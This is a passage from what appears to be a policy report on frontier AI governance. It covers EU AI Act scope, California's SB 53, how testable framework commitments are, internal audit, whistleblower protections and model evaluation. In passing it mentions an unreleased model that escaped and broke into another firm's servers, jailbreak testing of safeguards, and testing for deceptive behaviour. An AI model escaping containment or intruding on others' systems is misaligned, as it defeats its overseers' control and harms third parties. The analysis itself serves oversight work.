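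The official's position is sensible policy, but the Act's text does not clearly support it. A company places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent that breaks into another firm's servers has not been supplied to anyone. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, not accidental escapes.

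Virkkunen's life-cycle argument has more support. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start the life cycle at the beginning of the main training run. On this reading, a company that sells a model must also answer for how it handled the model earlier. The argument is harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale, because the company may not count as its "provider". This difficulty arises in the Hugging Face case, because Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the model responsible was unreleased.

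The Commission could also argue that internal use had already ended the exemption. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption would no longer apply if staff were using the model for ordinary work when it escaped. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. Recital 97 limits this argument by excluding models that a developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model would probably not qualify for this exclusion.

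The lawyers' argument is stronger for an unreleased model that only testers have used, and the Commission's is stronger for a model already in regular internal use. The question is less pressing in California, where a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a sufficiently large model. A cautious developer would write its framework to cover testing in any case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, already describes containing models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, well before its legal framework applies.

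### Vague promises and testable ones

Once the scope is settled, the developer has to write promises it can keep. Under SB 53, a company can pay up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and critics have already accused one developer of a violation. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Here is an invented clause of the vague kind:

> We will conduct appropriate evaluations of biological risk before major releases. Where we identify elevated risk, we may consult external experts and will apply proportionate safeguards.

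A testable version might read:

> Before anyone outside the company can use a new model, the biosecurity team will test the final version, with its refusal training removed, on the 100 laboratory problems in Annex B, allowing ten attempts at each. If it solves 40 or more, the company will not release it until its filters block at least 98% of the 1,000 harmful requests in Annex C. The head of safety will sign and date both results.

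Suppose the team tests the model in March, engineers continue training it until May, and the company releases it in June. The company has violated the testable clause, because nobody tested the final version, but it has not obviously violated the vague one, because an evaluation took place before the release. Or suppose the final version solves 43 problems and the filters block 96% of the harmful requests. Under the vague clause, executives could call those filters "proportionate" and release the model, but the testable clause would require them to wait.

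Precise commitments have drawbacks. If a framework promises ten attempts at each of 100 test problems and a computer crash leaves one problem with nine, the company has technically broken its promise. A bigger concern is that the problems may become a poor guide to what the model can do, while staff keep using them because the framework requires it. One remedy is to let the head of safety substitute a harder test, provided they give written reasons before the release. SB 53 already requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

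The maximum fine is too small to explain vague drafting by itself. Even for a developer just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, one violation costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably worry companies more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, which gives lawyers another reason for caution.

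EU rules call for somewhat more precision, because the Code asks signatories to define risk tiers and justify their criteria for accepting risk. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code still lets providers decide what is relevant and what counts as an adequate justification. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted its GPT-6 Astra model's refusals of dangerous requests as successes at the task, so that its tests would not understate what the model could do. Lena considers this choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI did not have to identify it as a judgement about which error to prefer. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where such judgements arise and require providers to explain each one.

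In its framework, OpenAI commits to an assessment of the document at least once every 12 months and to a public changelog within 30 days of a material update. An outsider can check both. The wording on risk decisions is looser. The company "may solicit and obtain" advice from outside experts, and it decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold by "a holistic judgment". The framework describes three tiers of cyber capability in some detail but does not attach particular safeguards to any of them. OpenAI does promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but it decides which levels are acceptable.

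One would expect this pattern from a company that wants to limit its liability, but an honest company might also write this way if it doubted that any fixed threshold would still make sense in a year. The text alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Scores for published frameworks

Vague wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%.

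| Part of the framework | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers questions such as who makes decisions and who audits them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance arrangements from other industries, whereas methods of risk analysis for frontier AI may still need developing. A developer can appoint a dedicated executive risk officer without any scientific advance, yet the median score for having one was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

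Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most frameworks described significant actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

The 12 companies published these frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and the scoring was done before SB 53 took effect. Developers therefore wrote vaguely even before they faced fines for breaking their own promises, though liability may strengthen the habit. To measure the law's effect, someone would have to score successive versions of the frameworks from before and after January 2026.

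In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The other five received a D or worse. The institute found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. The law may therefore have led developers to publish fuller frameworks but not to make firmer commitments.

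The two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute grades frameworks under the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues. Both organisations also want stricter safety practices. One of the index's indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with a policy, however good its testing is.

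A document's score is weak evidence of what the company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that commitments may not match practice, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A developer could quickly raise its score by copying its competitors' best paragraphs, while another might test its models carefully but write little about it. The Future of Life Institute partly addresses this by grading, in a separate domain, the risk assessments that companies have carried out. Five of the nine companies also answered its survey, but much of the evidence still comes from the companies themselves. Scores are more useful for identifying unenforceable promises, which a regulator can then ask the developer to rewrite.

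### One document or two

A developer can put its legal commitments and its working procedures in one document or in separate documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a framework template that combines the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code (METR, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have each kept an older voluntary document and written another to comply with the law.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework, released in December 2025, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage or loss of control over AI. Anthropic said that its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. That policy sets out what the company thinks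 best practice should be, even where this differs from what the law requires.

OpenAI (2026) explains its division in similar terms. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law, and the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts to "specific regulatory obligations". For EU purposes, the published Frontier Governance Framework only summarizes a Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code, so the AI Office can see commitments that aren't public.

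A company has good reasons to keep its voluntary document separate from the legal one. It can set ambitious goals in the voluntary document without risking a fine whenever it falls short. If there were only one document, lawyers would have reason to remove its boldest promises. Keeping two also lets engineers revise their working procedures quickly while the legal text stays stable enough for a regulator to follow.

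When a developer has both a Preparedness Framework and a legal framework, staff may follow one while the regulator enforces the other. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework and needed stronger safeguards. The legal framework has its own tiers for cyber capability, and its highest tier resembles "Critical" but does not use that word. Free Press Journal reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Unless both documents are updated together, their definitions could diverge.

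Voluntary promises are also easier to withdraw. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitments in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If those commitments had been part of its SB 53 framework, Anthropic could still have dropped them, but the law would have required it to publish a justification. SB 53's ban on misleading statements can still apply to the voluntary policy, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it will rarely apply to a sincere promise that the company later abandons.

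No study has compared developers that keep one document with those that keep two. A reasonable compromise is to keep both a legal document and a working one, publish a table that matches each legal commitment to the working procedure that fulfils it, and state that the stricter wording applies where the documents conflict. An inspector could then trace each commitment to the team responsible for it and see any that have no matching procedure.

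### How company practice becomes the legal standard

A court or regulator will eventually have to decide whether a framework is good enough, and research on American employment law suggests that it may look to what companies already do. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, studied internal grievance procedures, which let employees complain of discrimination within the company. Personnel journals told employers that these procedures would protect them in court, when little case law supported the claim. Many employers adopted them, and courts later began to give employers credit for having them. In 1998 the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

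In legal endogeneity, the organisations that a law regulates help to determine what it means. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea on about a thousand federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It looked for cases in which judges treated an organisational structure, such as a grievance procedure, as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked. Such deference became more common over time. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on features of the organisation that they couldn't observe directly.

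Industry practice has already partly become law, since legislators made safety frameworks compulsory after companies had adopted them voluntarily. Outsiders also find it hard to observe the quality of a test for biological risk, and judges deferred most when quality was hard to observe. If a court accepted common industry practice as adequate, it would be accepting frameworks with a median score of 18% on Stelling and colleagues' criteria.

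One helpful difference between frontier AI cases and employment cases is that the opponent in court will usually be the Commission or a state attorney general rather than a dismissed employee with a single lawyer. The AI Office can also hire specialists to judge a test on its merits, so it does not have to accept a test as state of the art just because most companies use it.

### Mandatory planning and its effect on pollution

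Laws that require companies to write their own plans can still improve results. The best comparison comes from Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), a study of pollution-prevention laws in 14 US states. These laws required manufacturing plants to examine how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for using or releasing less. The plants chose their own goals and generally did not have to carry out the plan.

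Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in these states with similar plants elsewhere. Plants that had to plan cut their reported toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others. The effect was detectable for about six years after a state adopted its law and then disappeared, for reasons her results do not establish. Plants may have made the cheapest improvements first, or planning may have become routine paperwork.

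The result is encouraging for laws such as SB 53, because an obligation to write a plan changed what plants did even though nobody dictated its contents. But the data came from the plants' own reports, which measured releases in pounds without adjusting for toxicity. Plants did not have to report a chemical if they used less than a set amount of it, so part of the apparent improvement could come from plants dropping out of the data.

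The incentives also differ. Planning can pay for itself in a factory, because wasting less solvent means buying less, but a developer that discovers a dangerous capability has to spend money on safeguards or delay a launch. Planning alone would therefore probably have a smaller effect in AI, unless regulators or competitors' customers reward the developer for what it finds. If the effect also fades as it did in the factories, a study of the first two or three years of SB 53 would overstate the law's long-run effect.

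## Assigning the assessment inside the company

A developer can assign the work of carrying out its framework to the people who build the model, to a separate risk or compliance department, or to internal auditors who report to the board. The builders know the model best, but they usually want to launch it and have more at stake in the launch than the auditors do. Large companies in other industries often use all three groups, in an arrangement called the three lines model.

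### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, promotes the Three Lines Model. The first line is the managers and staff whose work creates a risk and who must control it. The second line is specialists who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

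Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model on 100 laboratory problems before release. The research division trains the model and builds its filters. A risk team outside that division runs the test and can object to the launch. Auditors later check whether the risk team tested the final version and whether the problems were hard enough, and report their findings to the board. This arrangement can make both teams complacent if the researchers assume the risk team will catch their mistakes while the risk team relies on whatever data the researchers provide.

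The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice on systemic risk, divides responsibility in much the same way.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the Code's model arrangement | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the risk | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | First line |
| Supporting and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products | Second line |
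| Giving assurance that the process is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent | Third line |
| Overseeing the whole | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Board |

The Code presumes that a signatory with this arrangement has defined its responsibilities properly. A developer whose testers report to the head of research would fall outside the presumption, because the Code's model arrangement gives risk assessment to an executive with no stake in research or products. A signatory can still try to justify a different arrangement. The Code also lists internal audit among the levels of an organisation only "if available". SB 53 is looser still, requiring a large developer to describe its internal governance practices without specifying which ones it should have.

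### Resources, and what developers disclose

Under the Code, a signatory's management must also see that the people with these responsibilities get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A thorough test may take thousands of runs on chips that the company could otherwise use to train its next model. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of future AI systems a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. To judge whether resources are "appropriate", an inspector could start by comparing what the assessors asked for with what they got.

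Developers disclose posts and committees more readily than budgets. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can review the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and a way for staff to report policy breaches anonymously. Outsiders cannot tell from either arrangement how many people carry out assessments or how often the company follows their advice. METR's template framework has separate headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture, so a developer that adapts it will at least have to write something about each.

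In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks. They mostly found security certificates and outside tests of particular models. This fits the findings of Stelling and colleagues, who gave published frameworks low scores for internal audit.

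### Designing an internal audit function

Gomez and colleagues then discuss the choices a developer would face in setting up internal audit. They reason from auditing standards and examples in other industries, and do not test their proposals in a company.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. A model-level audit might check whether a biosecurity test reflects what the model can do. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date as people find new ways to defeat safeguards. A system-level audit might check whether the company's monitoring detects a suspicious request and whether anyone responds to the alert. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work. A governance-level audit, which relies mainly on interviews and documents, is the cheapest and stays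 valid longest.

It is also the easiest to pass while the controls themselves are failing. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax. It had risk registers and incident-handling procedures in 2017, when hackers exploited a known flaw that it had not patched. Auditing all three levels makes such a mismatch easier to spot but costs the most, though the auditors can spread the work over the year.

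In-house auditors know the company and can review sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Auditors drawn from the safety team may also have to check controls they helped design, which is why banking supervisors recommend a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, needs the company to share more secrets, and may hope to sell it other services.

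Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixed model, in which a permanent chief audit executive brings in specialists when necessary. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo, for example, moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024. The mixed model seems sensible for AI developers, but nobody has measured whether auditors find more faults under it than under the alternatives.

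An auditor with access only to organisation charts and policies can describe what the company intends. Procedures and system documents show whether the controls are well designed. To find out whether the controls work, the auditor needs interviews, incident records, logs and sometimes the model itself. More revealing material could do more damage if it leaked, and the worst case would be theft of the model weights.

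Developers can give assessors partial access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, time-limited and rate-limited access to the written reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. METR reviewed, by reading documents and without handling the weights, OpenAI's methods for testing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, so its review could support a conclusion about the method but not about the results. Auditing standards distinguish "reasonable assurance" from the weaker "limited assurance", and Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state plainly when restricted access means they can offer only limited assurance.

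**Reporting line and timing.** Internal auditors report to the board so that the executives they criticise cannot bury the findings. This protection is weak if the chief executive sets the chief auditor's bonus, or if the founder dominates the board. Audits can also be too infrequent. Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about two launches out of three. They suggest yearly audits for governance, automated monitoring for some systems, and reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an incident or an unexpected jump in capabilities.

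### Responsibility and results in other workplaces

Studies of other kinds of regulation give some idea of which structures are worth having. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined federal workforce data on 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each adopted various diversity programmes. The programmes that made someone responsible for progress worked best. After an employer set up a diversity committee, the odds of being a manager rose by about 19% for white women, 27% for black women and 12% for black men. Diversity training for managers had little effect on average, though it worked better where the employer had also made someone responsible for progress.

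The comparison followed each workplace over time, so permanent differences between employers cannot explain the result. However, a growing commitment to diversity might have led an employer both to create a committee and to promote more women. The committees could also track the share of managers from each group, whereas an AI safety committee has no comparable measure of risk.

Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large businesses in Australia about competition and consumer law. *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009) found that companies with more of the recommended formal elements, such as written policies and dedicated staff, reported somewhat better compliance management in practice. Managers' values, their oversight and the company's resources mattered too. The businesses described both their own systems and their own conduct, and could have exaggerated both to make a good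 impression. The survey is therefore much weaker evidence than the American workforce data, but it also suggests that a compliance department helps somewhat, and helps more when managers pay attention to it.

### Two accounts of privacy officers

Privacy law offers a closer parallel, because it asks technology companies to build a vague value into products that change quickly. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading corporate privacy officers and others in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). In the United States and Germany, they found senior officers who helped shape company strategy and worked through specialists in the business units. They thought vague law could strengthen these officers' position if an active regulator and public criticism made the company nervous about how the law might be interpreted.

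Ari Waldman was much more pessimistic in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He argued that policies, impact assessments and compliance software were taking the place of privacy protection, and that lawyers and software vendors were defining the law in ways that suited companies. For an earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers and others who worked on products, and found that the chief privacy officers' ideas rarely reached them.

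The two accounts differ partly because the researchers spoke to different people. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out privacy officers with a reputation for leadership, who had good reason to believe in their own influence. Waldman looked further down the organisation, and at the market for compliance products that grew around newer laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Both accounts could be true of the same company, if its privacy officer advises the chief executive while its engineers fill in a form after finishing the design. A regulator of AI developers should therefore interview engineers as well as the head of safety. Neither study measured how well companies protected people's data.

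### Safety officers in university laboratories

AI researchers probably have more in common with university scientists than with factory workers. They are hard to replace, used to working independently, and often know more about the hazard than their inspectors. Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied how an American research university introduced a new system for managing environmental, health and safety rules in its laboratories. In *Governing the Gap* (2011), they observed that full conformity was unattainable because laboratories kept changing and scientists guarded their autonomy.

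Some staff nevertheless kept the laboratories close to the rules, using an approach Huising and Silbey call "relational regulation". They treated gaps between rule and practice as normal and talked about them openly. They asked questions without assuming they knew the answer, pieced together what different people told them, and devised solutions that scientists could live with. Colleagues who saw their job as completing a checklist had less success.

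Huising's later article *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) compared two groups of safety specialists in a university. The health physicists, who dealt with radiation, did menial laboratory work themselves. They got to know the researchers, who came to follow their advice. The biosafety officers left this work to others and had much more trouble getting scientists to comply, although they too had formal authority.

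An AI developer could apply this by placing a safety specialist with each research team to help prepare test environments and fix access permissions. The specialist would hear early that the team had changed the model. But a specialist who grows close to the team may find it harder to object to a launch, which is one reason to keep auditors outside the team. The laboratory studies describe how staff gained cooperation but do not report accident rates. Working compromises are also less suitable for rules that protect model weights, because a developer can't tolerate even an occasional theft, whereas a laboratory can tolerate a few badly labelled bottles.

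### Responsible-AI staff

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this kind of work in AI, on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. In the early ones, testing often depended on a volunteer who cared about it. By 2023, many companies had dedicated posts, internal policies and regular procedures. In a few, good documentation counted towards employees' performance targets.

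This work continued to lack support, and more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave it lower priority than developing and launching AI. Testers often had to fit into a product team's timetable, which left time only for superficial checks, and leaders resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners feared their own procedures were becoming box-ticking. Internal review boards remained fairly rare and often lacked clear authority. Existing or expected regulation helped staff argue for resources, so a law may strengthen these teams even before enforcement begins.

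These findings call for some caution. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. People who volunteer to talk about responsible AI may be unusually frustrated, and almost any specialist would like more time and money. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, though their conclusions are unflattering to the industry. More importantly, most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind because so little exists. Frontier developers have more money than most companies and employ many people who joined because they worry about the technology, but they also face stronger pressure to launch quickly.

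### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, examining designs on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. Boeing's staff did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

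The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. It described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some representatives had raised safety concerns inside the company but not with the FAA, and Boeing had not adequately addressed those concerns. In 2015, a Boeing engineer had asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS dangerous.

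The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, also found signs of undue pressure in 2019. Boeing later reorganised the unit. In February 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA at Congress's request concluded that the new structure reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through employees' salaries and furlough rankings.

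The survey measured perceptions, so it can't show that pressure caused the crashes, which had several causes. But Boeing's representatives had protections that an AI developer's testers lack. They acted for the FAA under federal rules, and the FAA could overrule them. A tester at an AI company works only for the company, and no regulator has to approve the model before release.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

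The clearest warning sign is that the assessors cannot delay a release. An organisation chart will not show this, but an inspector can ask what happens if the head of safety refuses to sign, and when that last happened. A company that has never postponed a launch may have had only safe models, so the inspector should also look for cases where it kept a launch date despite bad test results.

Conflicts of interest in pay are easier to check. If the people who test a model earn a bonus when it ships on time, they lose money by finding a fault that delays it. The Code lists incentives among its indicators of a healthy risk culture. Boeing had a similar commercial incentive because it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator. A developer can remove the conflict by paying assessors the same whether or not the model ships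 on time, and by having someone outside the product division decide their promotions.

Bad news can also soften on its way to the board. In this invented example, each author has shortened the last one's account:

Suppose a tester reports that the final model solved 43 of the 100 laboratory problems, when the limit is 40, and that the filters blocked 96% of harmful requests, when the company promised 98%. In the summary for executives, this becomes "Biosecurity results are close to the agreed limits. Work on the filters continues." On the slide for the board, it becomes "Biosecurity testing complete."

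Every sentence in the example is true or nearly true, but the directors would not learn that the model had failed. An inspector can detect this by comparing the three documents. A company can make it less likely by sending the tester's own page to the board committee and letting the chief auditor meet the directors without executives present.

### Whistleblower channels

Employees may need another way to report a problem if the normal route fails. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports about catastrophic risks and violations of the Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the company must update the employee every month on its response and inform the board every quarter. Employees can also report directly to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

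Protection from retaliation depends on who reports and what they report. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill noted that California already protected employees who report legal violations to the authorities. Such violations now include a large developer's breach of its own framework. The Act added protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that involves no violation, but only for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The table applies the Institute for Law & AI's reading to three people.

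| Who reports | "The company broke its framework" | "This model is catastrophically dangerous, though no rule was broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity tester on the staff | Protected | Protected |
| Product engineer on the staff | Protected | Probably not, unless a court reads "covered employee" broadly |
| Contractor hired to attack the model and find faults | Not protected | Not protected |

The exclusion of contractors is a serious gap, because developers often hire them for safety testing. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* objects that developers have to report an assessment of catastrophic risk but not the details of any particular risk, which leaves a loosely defined group of employees to warn the authorities. Those employees would also need to judge whether a danger is large enough to count as catastrophic under the Act. A tester who expects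 30 deaths has no protection under this part of the law, because the threshold is more than 50.

The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrow wording to amendments of early September 2025. Earlier drafts had covered contractors and board members. Its December 2025 investigation compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, all of which protect more workers and a wider range of reports. It also described the Act as protecting most reports only after harm has occurred, which seems too harsh. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but the term "critical safety incident" determines which employees the Act covers. Those employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable risk, so they need not wait for anyone to be hurt.

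Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly, and that companies were worried about their trade secrets. These concerns may justify limits on what employees can say in public, but they are a weaker reason to leave contractors unprotected when they report problems to the Attorney General.

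The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit may worry a company more, since the employee can ask a court to stop the retaliation, and the employer may have to prove that it had another reason for its actions. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, such cases are likely to be slow and expensive because the statute doesn't make clear which remedies are available.

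Many employees also own company shares, which can be worth far more than their salary. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address such clawbacks.

The EU's whistleblower directive is broader and protects contractors. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, which the office did in November 2025. But the directive works through member states' laws, and many of the people who test frontier models work in California or London, where they may not be able to rely on it.

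## Testing the model and assembling the evidence

Whoever assesses a model has to turn a general worry, such as help with biological weapons, into results that can support or block a launch. SB 53 leaves the method to each developer's framework, while the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to list the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the steps. They must finish the whole process before putting a model on the market, and run lighter tests during development at points they chose beforehand, such as after a set amount of training.

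### Listing the risks and setting thresholds

Every signatory's list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent of harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other risks, taking into account incidents and near misses with similar models, and describe that search to the AI Office.

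For each risk, the developer writes scenarios. One might read: "A biology graduate with little laboratory experience uses the model for three months to grow a dangerous virus in a rented laboratory." The scenario helps the developer decide what to test, because it shows where the graduate would need the most help.

The developer then sets thresholds. Under the Code, it defines measurable "risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached, so the developer has to describe in advance what a more dangerous model could do. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that fixing the tiers beforehand stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Signatories may still revise their frameworks, but they must record what they changed and why, so an inspector can check whether a developer changed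 a threshold shortly after a bad test result.

The Code also requires a safety margin. The invented framework described earlier forbids releasing a model without strong filters if it solves 40 or more of 100 laboratory problems. Suppose a model solves 37. If the 100 problems are a random sample of a much larger set, a model that could solve 40% of that set would score 37 or lower about 30% of the time by luck, and 31 or lower only about 4% of the time. A developer that wants to be fairly sure its model is below the line should therefore treat a score of 32 or more as too high. The margin must also allow for tests that understate the model's ability, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that fail. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

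### Choosing tests and drawing out the model's full ability

A set of questions is cheap and easy to repeat, but it mostly measures knowledge. Practical tasks, such as finding the flaw in a failed experiment, resemble the scenario more closely. An uplift study is closer still, because it compares people who use the model with people who don't, but it takes longer and costs more. The Code allows all of these and also requires open-ended testing to look for abilities and behaviour that nobody predicted.

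Each test must accurately measure what it is meant to measure, be informative about the world outside the test, and be repeatable by someone else. The measurement can be wrong if the questions were in the training data, or if a software fault cuts the model off halfway through its answers. The results may not apply outside the test if it contains only tidy problems with one right answer.

A low score may also mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability. Doing so is called elicitation. Testers try better prompts, give the model tools and more time to reason, and sometimes train it further. They should also test a version with few or no safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Under the Code, their efforts must at least match those of people who might misuse the model. The Code suggests that 20 business days are enough for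 most risks and methods, so an inspector should ask why if the testers had only four.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much a test result can depend on elicitation. In one test of speeding up computer code, the model made a program up to 427 times faster with an experimental set of tools, more than twice the speedup it achieved with the standard set. A developer that had tried only the standard tools would have understated what the model could do.

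The same system card describes how Anthropic assessed whether the model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Most of the automatic tests had become too easy to rule this out, because the model had reached the top of them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the final count, none of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had initially given answers suggesting that it could. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection.

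Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and its employees know the work well. But answers from 16 people with a stake in the company are a weak substitute for a measurement, and rechecking only the inconvenient answers can move the result in only one direction. Asking all 16 the clarified question would have been better.

The Code reduces some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the developer has already assessed, if it scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from trivial differences. This saves time on minor models, but it depends on the quick tests being good enough to detect a difference.

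### Judging the safeguards

If a model might have a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it depends on safeguards such as refusal training, filters and limits on who can use it. Signatories of the Code must test these safeguards against attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) or retraining the model to stop refusing. The more the release decision relies on a safeguard, the more thorough the test must be. Signatories must also report the risk both with safeguards in place and with the model's full ability drawn out, which shows how much the safeguards must reduce the risk.

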